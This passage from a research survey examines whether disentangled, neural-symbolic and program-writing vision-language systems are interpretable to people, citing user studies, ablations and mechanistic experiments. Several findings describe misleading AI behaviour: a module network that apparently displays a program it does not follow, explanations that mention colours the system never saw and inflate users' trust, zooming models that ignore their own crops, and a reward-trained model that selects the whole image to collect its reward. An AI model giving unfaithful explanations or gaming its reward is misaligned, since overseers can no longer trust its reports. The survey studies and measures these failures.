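Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, trained five kinds of recommendation model on four datasets covering films, books, music and businesses. They found that more disentangled codes were also more interpretable by their measure, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.95. Disentanglement was not consistently related to the quality of the recommendations. On the film data, for example, the model that made the best recommendations had the least disentangled code.

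Dervishaj and colleagues' study had no human participants, and the strong correlation it found between disentanglement and interpretability is partly built into the measure, because both scores use the same classifiers. They scored disentanglement with DCI, in which classifiers predict the factors from the code. To score interpretability, they used two standard methods (LIME and SHAP) to estimate which numbers in the code each classifier relied on, then checked how much the classifiers differed in the numbers they used.

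These measures are similar. For a code with two numbers, both scores are 1 if one classifier relies only on the first number and the other only on the second, and both are 0 if each classifier relies equally on both numbers. The shuffled hue code would also score well, because the classifiers were decision trees, which can learn that 35, 212 and 340 all mean red. The scores show whether the code stores different factors in different numbers, but not whether a person could tell what those numbers mean.

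Marconato and colleagues propose a test that would detect the shuffled code. After checking that a number depends on only one factor, one takes many pairs of values and compares their distance in the factor with their distance in the code. The rank correlation between these distances is 1 for the ordered hue code and would be close to 0 for a random shuffle.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

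In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) did test people, using a task similar to the naming game. A participant sees a target image and a second image, with a slider for each number in the second image's code. Moving a slider immediately redraws the second image. The participant has to make it closely match the target, and can skip to the next target after 30 seconds.

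The main experiment used two datasets. One had flat figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, and the other had curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. Fifteen online workers per dataset tried five targets with each of three models: a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors.

| | Disentanglement score (DCI) | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
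| Shapes, plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| Shapes, VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| Shapes, true factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves, plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Curves, VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Curves, true factors | 1.00 | 83% |

This is the clearest evidence that disentanglement helps people. However, Ross and colleagues built the fully disentangled model from known factors, which they chose because people understand them, instead of training a network to discover it from images. The model was therefore aligned as well as disentangled, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The VAE codes were learned, but they were only partly disentangled, and their differences from the other models were less certain.

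The two VAEs had the same disentanglement score, but people found the one for the shapes much harder. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the difficulty of the VAE for the curves at 4.1, almost the same as with the true factors. They rated the one for the shapes at 6.2, closer to the plain autoencoder's 6.9. In a small pilot in which participants thought aloud, one person found that two of the sliders for the shapes moved the object diagonally, much like the rotated code *u* and *v*, but with horizontal and vertical position in place of size and redness. The VAE for the curves had separate sliders for slope and height, and another participant quickly recognised both.

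The choice of task also mattered. In a simpler test, people saw example images and guessed whether one number in the code was low, medium or high. For the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Participants could match pictures without working out what the number meant. The true factors also included an angle, whose low and high values look almost the same because 0° and 360° are the same direction. So a number can represent exactly one familiar property and still be hard to read from examples.

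Ross and colleagues then tested handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors, with 15 people per model. They accepted looser matches and allowed more time. Participants reached 38% of the targets with a plain autoencoder and 40% with a VAE, so the VAE did little better despite its reputation for being more interpretable. They reached 62% with β-TCVAE, which is trained to separate factors more strongly. They did best, at 73%, with a model trained using digit labels, which gave them a separate control for choosing the digit. These figures exclude anyone who rebuilt no images, which probably inflates the scores of the harder models, since more people would have failed with them.

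Ten other participants thought aloud while they worked and could write a name next to each control. For the digit control, they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". They did not agree on what one of β-TCVAE's sliders did, and named it "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0".

People who understood the sliders often knew which one to move and in which direction. Those who did not tried one slider after another and watched whether the match improved. This sometimes worked, so reaching a target does not prove that someone understood the code. However, the differences in naming suggest that the scores were not just luck.

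*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) also compares the words people use to describe concepts. Its method learns concepts without concept labels. People described these concepts in more similar terms than they did an earlier method's concepts, and were up to 25% more accurate at spotting an image that did not belong with the others. This agreement is useful evidence that a concept has a shared meaning, but it does not show that people can follow how a system uses the concept to answer a question.

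### Clear steps and poor predictions

Hu and colleagues tested whether people could follow a question-answering system. At each step of a CLEVR question, their Stack Neural Module Network runs all its modules and averages their results, giving most of the weight to one. It stores the resulting attention maps in a stack, and later steps take the most recent map first. The whole system can learn from answers alone, but Hu and colleagues also trained a version on annotated programs.

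Online workers saw the chosen module, the most important words and the attention map for each step. They rated how clearly they understood the steps in 200 examples per system, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a separate test, they predicted whether the system would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. The system answered half of these 200 examples correctly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, Hu and colleagues included MAC, which also shows attention at each step but has no named modules.

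| | Clarity (1–4) | Correct predictions | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, annotated programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the modules much clearer than MAC's steps. But they could not predict the failures of the system they rated clearest reliably better than by guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version had learned to display the annotated program without following it to answer the question, which would make the display unfaithful.

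The results are too uncertain to confirm that explanation. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the eight-point difference between the two module systems and the six-point difference between the better one and MAC could both be due to chance. The study does show that a large gain in perceived clarity need not bring a comparable gain in the ability to predict mistakes.

The study also says little about disentangled codes, because the modules pass one another attention maps instead of a scene table.

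### Can explanations expose a colour fault?

Few user studies test disentangled VQA systems directly. Later studies of VQA explanations mostly examine other designs, but one tested a fault that a scene table should make visible.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, secretly gave end-to-end systems greyscale images while participants saw the same images in colour. The systems answered questions about CLEVR scenes and photographs, and could explain their answers in a sentence. Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. In every greyscale example, the system answered wrongly but would have answered correctly in colour. Participants rated the system's abilities, including recognising colours, shapes and materials, from 1 to 5.

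All the ratings rose, although the colour rating should have fallen, or at least stayed low, if the explanations had exposed the fault. For one system on CLEVR scenes, the colour rating rose from 1.69 to 1.93 and the shape rating from 2.08 to 2.95. The explanations often named colours that the system could not have detected. One mentioned "a large yellow shiny cylinder" when the system's image contained only shades of grey.

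The explanations may have helped people notice that colour was this system's weak point, since the gap between its colour and shape ratings grew from 0.39 to 1.02. On photographs, however, the gap shrank for both systems tested. Sieker and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the systems look more competent without giving people a much better idea of what was wrong.

Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that highlights the parts of a document relevant to a question and its answer. Participants could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and could often recover the correct answer from the highlighted parts alone. They also reported that they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong. This result may not carry over to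 CLEVR-style programs, because highlighted text is easier to check than a chain of operations on objects.

A scene table would probably have made the greyscale fault easier to find. If NS-VQA received grey images, it would still have to fill in the colour column, and a person could compare each entry with the coloured objects they saw. Several wrong colours beside mostly correct shapes would suggest that the model was not receiving colour. But the table only helps people who check it, and those who see a neat list of objects and a sensible program may simply trust the answer.

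## What changes when large pretrained models do the seeing and write the programs?

Large pretrained models remove much of the labelling and hand-coding that earlier neural-symbolic systems needed. A system can now answer questions about ordinary photographs, or solve an unfamiliar puzzle, by writing a program that a person can read. But the program's steps are often calls to other large networks. Because a single call can handle most of the task, a readable program may explain very little about how the system reached its answer.

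### Programs that call other models

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, replaced the trained question parser with Codex, a language model that writes code. For each question, Codex receives a description of the available functions and writes a short Python program that uses them. Most of the functions call a pretrained network:

| Function | What it returns | Network |
|---|---|---|
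| `find` | a crop of the image for each object that matches a phrase | GLIP |
| `verify_property` | whether an object has a property | X-VLM |
| `compute_depth` | an estimate of how far away something is | MiDaS |
| `simple_query` | the answer to a short question about a crop | BLIP-2 |
| `llm_query` | the answer to a question of general knowledge | GPT-3 |

In one example, the question is "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" The program finds eight muffins and two children, divides eight by two, and returns 4. Python does the division, so no network has to learn it.

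ViperGPT answered 48.1% of GQA questions correctly without any training on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 alone. The best GQA-trained system in the comparison scored 72.1%.

Surís and colleagues claim that running the program in Python guarantees faithfulness by construction. As with NS-VQA's executor, this is true of the order of the steps and of what passes between them. It is also an improvement on module networks, because GLIP learned to find objects before anyone put it in this system, so `find` cannot gradually take over the job of a later step. But the guarantee does not extend to what happens inside a function. For "What colour is the cube left of the blue sphere?", Codex could write either of these programs:

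- Find the blue sphere and the cubes, keep the cube whose centre is further left than the sphere's, and ask `simple_query` for the colour of that crop.
- Pass the whole image and the whole question to `simple_query`.

Python would run both programs exactly as written. In the first, a person can check the sphere, the cube and the comparison of their positions. The second is a line of Python that calls an end-to-end network.

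### How much came from BLIP-2

Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) investigated the source of ViperGPT's advantage over BLIP-2 in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*. In the original ViperGPT experiments, Codex had a different selection of functions for each task. When they gave it the full set every time, the average gain over BLIP-2 on GQA and OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 8.7 points to −0.8. The 8.7-point gain is somewhat inflated because their own runs of BLIP-2 scored lower than its developers had reported. Against the published scores, the original gain was 4.7 points.

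They then removed functions from the system. The table shows the results on GQA under two scoring methods. The usual one requires the same wording as the reference answer, while the other asks a language model whether the answer is correct:

| | Same wording | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 41.9% | 51.1% |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 31.8% | 46.9% |
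| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 39.0% | 47.8% |

When a language model scored the answers on four datasets with open answers, the version with only BLIP-2 kept 95% of the full system's performance, and the version without BLIP-2 kept 84%. Khandelwal and colleagues take the 84% as a sign that the other modules can substitute for BLIP-2. Under the datasets' usual scores, however, the version without BLIP-2 kept only about half of the full system's performance. The language model's scoring is probably more accurate, since it was right in 93% of a sample of cases where the two methods disagreed.

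When BLIP-2 was the only module, the programs often consisted of a single call to it. A reader can see from such a program which network answered, but not how. Readers learn much more from a program when each call returns something they can check at a glance, such as whether a crop shows a cube. Accuracy scores do not distinguish between the two kinds of program.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tried breaking questions down in English instead of code. A language model generated follow-up questions for BLIP-2 one at a time, then produced the final answer. This method reached 92% of the comparable programs' performance on open-answer questions and beat them on two multiple-choice tests by 4 and 17 points. The follow-up questions are easy to read, but the language model combines the replies internally, so a reader can no longer verify that the answer follows from them.

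### Asking a large model for the symbols

Stein and colleagues compare trained perception networks with prompted models and recommend prompting. People still write the program, and a large pretrained model supplies only the symbols. Nothing is trained on the final answers, so the model isn't pushed to learn reasoning shortcuts.

On CLEVR, the best prompted system was 15 points more accurate than the best system trained with Scallop or ISED, two methods for learning through a program. But at identifying plants from photographs of leaves, the trained system was 31 points ahead.

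The leaf program is a decision tree that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. Stein and colleagues asked people to judge Scallop's descriptions of leaves that it had classified correctly and the prompted model had not. The judges rejected its description of the edge 59% of the time and of the shape 60% of the time, and they hardly agreed about texture. Scallop had apparently learned to report whatever properties led to the right species, whether or not they were visible. These leaves were a selected group, but the result suggests that part of the trained system's lead came from symbols that a person would not accept.

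The prompted system was also less sensitive to small changes in the images. Adding slight noise to the leaf photographs lowered its accuracy by 6 points, compared with 11 for the trained system. On CLEVR, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with a program than when it reasoned in words, especially on long questions.

Stein and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the open problem was deciding which symbols and which program to use, now that recognising symbols was no longer the main difficulty. Work from 2026 has made considerable progress on this open problem.

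### Language models that write the rules

Eiter and colleagues had language models write logical rules for a VQA system. A rule for filtering by colour looks roughly like this:

`state(T+1, X) :- filter_blue(T), state(T, X), has_color(X, blue)`

One rule puts object X in the list after step T if T filters for blue, X was already in the list, and X is blue. Eiter and colleagues took a complete set of rules, deleted every rule that mentioned one operation, and gave the language model up to ten examples to help it restore the missing rules. Each example contained a description of the scene, the question as a program, and the right answer.

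A solver tested every rule the language model suggested. If a rule had a syntax error or gave the wrong answer, the model was told and tried again. The system accepted a rule only if all the earlier examples still worked. One faulty draft of a rule for checking an object's attributes also required the object to be burnt. A person who reads that rule can see the mistake immediately.

Gemini 3 Pro restored all nine CLEVR operations tested to 100% accuracy, and eleven GQA operations to between 98.9% and 100%. Weaker models were less reliable. Llama 3, for instance, reached only 32% on the GQA operation that selects objects by name.

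Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, went further and started from an empty file. Each model had one hour, a solver and 100 training examples, and had to write the whole set of rules by itself:

| Author of the rules | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% |
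| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% |
| People | 100% | 77.5% |

The models' scores are averages of three runs, each on 200 questions. GPT-5's rules for GQA gave no answer to most questions, so a user would have noticed the failure.

These scores measure how well the models write rules and don't test their perception, because both studies took the scenes and the question programs from the datasets' annotations. Amizadeh and colleagues' logic had already answered nearly all GQA questions from such annotations, but people had to write that logic by hand, and now the models can write it.

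The length of model-written rule sets is a new problem for readers. Opus wrote 343 rules for GQA, while the human-written version has 57. Each rule is readable, but checking how 343 of them interact is a lot of work. The same rules apply to every question, though, so people need to check them only once, whereas ViperGPT writes a new program for each question.

### Writing the scene and the program together

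In *Vis2State*, Jin, Liu and Qian (2026) let a vision-language model write both the scene description, called the state, and the program. Nobody chooses the columns or operations in advance. For a puzzle about pushing a box to a flag, the model might list the positions of the walls, the player, the box and the flag, then write a program that searches for the shortest sequence of pushes. The program receives the state but not the image.

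The model can also inspect the image with simple tools that crop a region, read the colour of a pixel or outline areas of one colour. If the program fails or returns an implausible result, the model can correct the state, the program or both. In one box puzzle, the model without these tools misplaced the flag, overlooked a wall and answered "2". With Vis2State, it recorded the right positions and found the minimum of four pushes.

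Jin and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four collections of visual puzzles. The last column gives the best result among the other models in their comparison:

| | Model alone | With tools and code | Vis2State | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 82.3% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 81.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| VisualPuzzles | 61.6% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
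| VisuLogic | 35.5% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 44.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| PuzzleVQA | 85.2% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 86.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Most of the improvement comes from the tools and the ability to run code. Requiring an explicit state adds six points on VisuLogic and one to two on the other benchmarks, but makes the model write 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text. For interpretability, the state may be worth the extra text even where accuracy barely changes, because it puts the system's assumptions about the image in one place.

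Because the model receives the question, its state could already contain the answer, but Jin and colleagues have some evidence against this. They took 400 questions that the programs had answered correctly, changed each state so that a different answer became right, and reran the same program. The program gave the new answer 98.0% of the time on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% on PuzzleVQA. When they made changes that should not affect the answer, it stayed correct at least 98.5% of the time. In these examples, then, the programs did compute the answer from the state.

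The trace still has a gap, because the program's result goes back to the vision-language model, which may submit a different answer or submit one without having written a state at all. NS-VQA's executor can do neither. Even if the submitted answer matches the program's result, a person can't be sure it came from the program, since the model might have reached the same answer another way.

Misreading the image also remains a common problem. Jin and colleagues sorted 1,709 errors that DeepSeek made without Vis2State. The system corrected 76% of the errors in search and calculation, but only 55% of those in perception and 51% of those in working out the puzzle's rules.

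### Doubts that cannot change the answer

NS-VQA's table doesn't record the parser's confidence in each entry. *WINE* describes a system that keeps a set of possible values for every attribute and determines whether the remaining uncertainty matters. Before the system examines an attribute, the set includes every value. A small vision-language model then examines the object, and the system narrows the set to the most probable values that together account for at least 80% of the probability.

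A list of objects becomes two lists, *M* for objects that certainly belong to it and *U* for those that possibly do. If *E*(*o*) is the set of values still possible for object *o*, a filter for value *v* computes

*M*′ = {*o* in *M* : *E*(*o*) = {*v*}},  *U*′ = {*o* in *U* : *v* is in *E*(*o*)}

If *M*′ contains an object, the answer to "Is there one?" is "yes", however uncertain the rest of the scene is. If *U*′ is empty, the answer is "no".

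Suppose the system has identified object 1 in the example scene as a cube and objects 2 and 3 as blue, but has not determined which of these two is the sphere. It can already answer "What colour is the sphere?", because both candidates are blue, but not "What size is the sphere?", because one is small and the other large. In such cases it examines the attribute expected to remove the most ambiguity from the program's steps. If it runs out of attributes to examine, it passes the question to a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

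This shows a reader which doubts could have changed the answer, which neither a plain table nor a list of probabilities does. A single remaining answer is also provably correct if the scene's structure and the program are correct and every set contains the true value. In practice, the sets sometimes miss the true value. On GQA, 13.3% of the answers the system gave without the larger model were wrong, compared with 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions.

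The combined system answered 78.3% of the GQA questions correctly and called the larger model for fewer than half of them. Qwen3-VL-8B alone scored 76.5%. But the test covered only the colour and material questions that the system supports, which make up about 15% of GQA's balanced validation set. The system also received the program and the objects' names, positions and relations from annotations. These annotations settled 670 of the 10,509 questions before the system examined any attributes. The system made 194 fewer errors than Qwen3-VL-8B alone, but those 670 questions account for 174 of them, and the other 20 could be due to chance.

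In a larger test, the system scored 78.9% with the annotations, 76.1% when simple rules guessed the relations from the objects' positions, and 69.7% when a small model also wrote the programs. Qwen3-VL-8B, which needs only the image and the question, scored 76.5% on the same questions, so the readable system was more accurate only when the annotations already described most of the scene.

### An index inside the network

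Some researchers look for symbols inside vision-language models instead of adding them from outside. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, handles the binding problem, which is keeping track of which features belong to which object. A network that represents "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" separately also has to record, for example, that the square is the red one. A scene table does this by putting an object's values in the same row.

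In the main task, the model is given a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that describes all but one of them, and it has to describe the remaining one. Just before it did so, its internal state reflected that object's position most clearly in layers 19 and 20, and the object's colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. The model seemed to locate the object first and then retrieve its colour and shape.

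To test whether the model uses this information, Assouel and colleagues copied activity from one run into another. Suppose an image contains objects A and B, and the caption already mentions A, so the model should describe B. In a second image the two objects have changed places. If an attention head carries the position of the next object, copying its output from the second run into the first should direct the model to the place where A stands, and make it describe A. They measured the effect of each head as

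*s* = (*M*(*c*\*)[*a*\*] − *M*(*c*\*)[*a*]) − (*M*(*c*)[*a*\*] − *M*(*c*)[*a*])

Here *M*(*c*)[*a*] is the model's score for the original answer *a* in the normal run *c*, *c*\* is the run with the copied activity, and *a*\* is the answer that the copying should produce. The heads with a large effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21. A similar test, which replaced B with a new object in the same place, identified the heads that retrieve the features. These were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

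They then tried swapping the positions directly. For two places in a grid, they took the difference between the vectors that attention uses to find image patches there and averaged it over many images. They added this average to the patches of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of one shape, the model named the colour of the other 93–99% of the time, depending on the pair of places. In the example scene, the equivalent change would make the model call the red cube blue, although the image is the same. Because of the averaging, the difference contains no information about what the objects look like, so in this respect the position code works like a row number in a table.

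The same code helps to explain errors. Models often mix up objects that share colours or shapes, and Assouel and colleagues found that the position code was weaker in such images. They replaced it with an average from images whose objects were more distinct:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, code replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

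The repair closes about half of the gap, so a weak position code is one cause of the errors but probably not the only one.

These experiments explain one step of the computation, in which the model looks up an object by its position. They do not show how the model recognises red, or how it would plan the answer to a question with several steps. A user also cannot read the position code directly from the network's numbers. The researchers needed many artificial images with known positions to find it, and they studied only one model. But they established what the code does by changing it and observing the answer, which is stronger evidence than a displayed trace that nobody has tested this way.

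Some of the grouping may already happen before the language model receives the image. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) ran a test like Dev and colleagues' on several networks, using a small classifier to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. The classifier was right 90.2% of the time with DINOv2, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It reached only 76.3% with MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, so the ability depends on the training. When they removed this information from the network, it did worse on other tasks.

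### Pointing at one object at a time

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traces binding errors to a side effect of representing features separately. In Qwen2.5-VL, the codes for a red T and a red L overlap because both include "red". When the model had to find a green T, its attention went mainly to objects that were green or Ts. A separate code for every combination would avoid this interference but be much less useful for unfamiliar combinations. Representing colour and shape separately can therefore lead to errors when a scene contains many objects.

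People deal with such scenes by attending to one object after another. Molmo, a model trained to write down each object's coordinates before giving a total, does something similar. Its training doesn't check where it attends internally, but Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moved from object to object along with the written coordinates, and matched them best in layer 19. When they replaced the attention for one point with that for another, the model tended to write the other point's coordinates. If the replacement came from later in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

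In this task, the written steps correspond to the model's internal search and improve its accuracy. Other models stopped making binding errors in tests of counting and visual search when they were trained to point.

### Explanations in words and cropped images

Written steps do not always match the computation so well. Some vision-language models reason in words and also zoom in on parts of the image, so their explanation is a series of sentences and crops. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tested whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, rely on the crops. In one experiment, the researchers replaced each crop with a different part of the image and left the text as it was. In another, they kept the crops and inserted mistakes into the text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large images, and on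 HR-Bench 4K, which also uses very detailed images:

| | Wrong crops, V\* Bench | Wrong text, V\* Bench | Wrong crops, HR-Bench | Wrong text, HR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 | −0.8 | −13.3 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 | −0.1 | −4.5 |

These models gave almost as many correct answers when the close-up showed the wrong part of the image, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A person who sees the model zoom in on an object would naturally assume that the answer came from the close-up, so the zoom can mislead them.

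These figures may understate how much the crops matter, because the models still had the full image and the unchanged text could already describe what the original crop had shown. But many of the original crops were poor evidence. GPT-4o judged that DeepEyes's crops supported its answer in 50% of the V\* Bench cases, and Pixel-Reasoner's in 26%.

Programs restrict such behaviour more tightly. When ViperGPT passes a crop to `simple_query`, BLIP-2 receives only that crop, so a wrong crop forces it to answer from the wrong part of the image. Vis2State's programs likewise followed nearly all the changes to their states. The two zooming models, by contrast, can ignore a crop because they have other ways to reach the answer.

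The researchers blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in but not for choosing a useful region. They trained a new model with an extra reward when a separate model could answer the question from the crops alone, and made this reward larger for smaller crops. Without the preference for small crops, the model learned to select very large regions, sometimes the entire image. With it, the share of V\* Bench cases in which the crops supported the answer rose to 61%. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but wrong text lowered it by 17.8 points.
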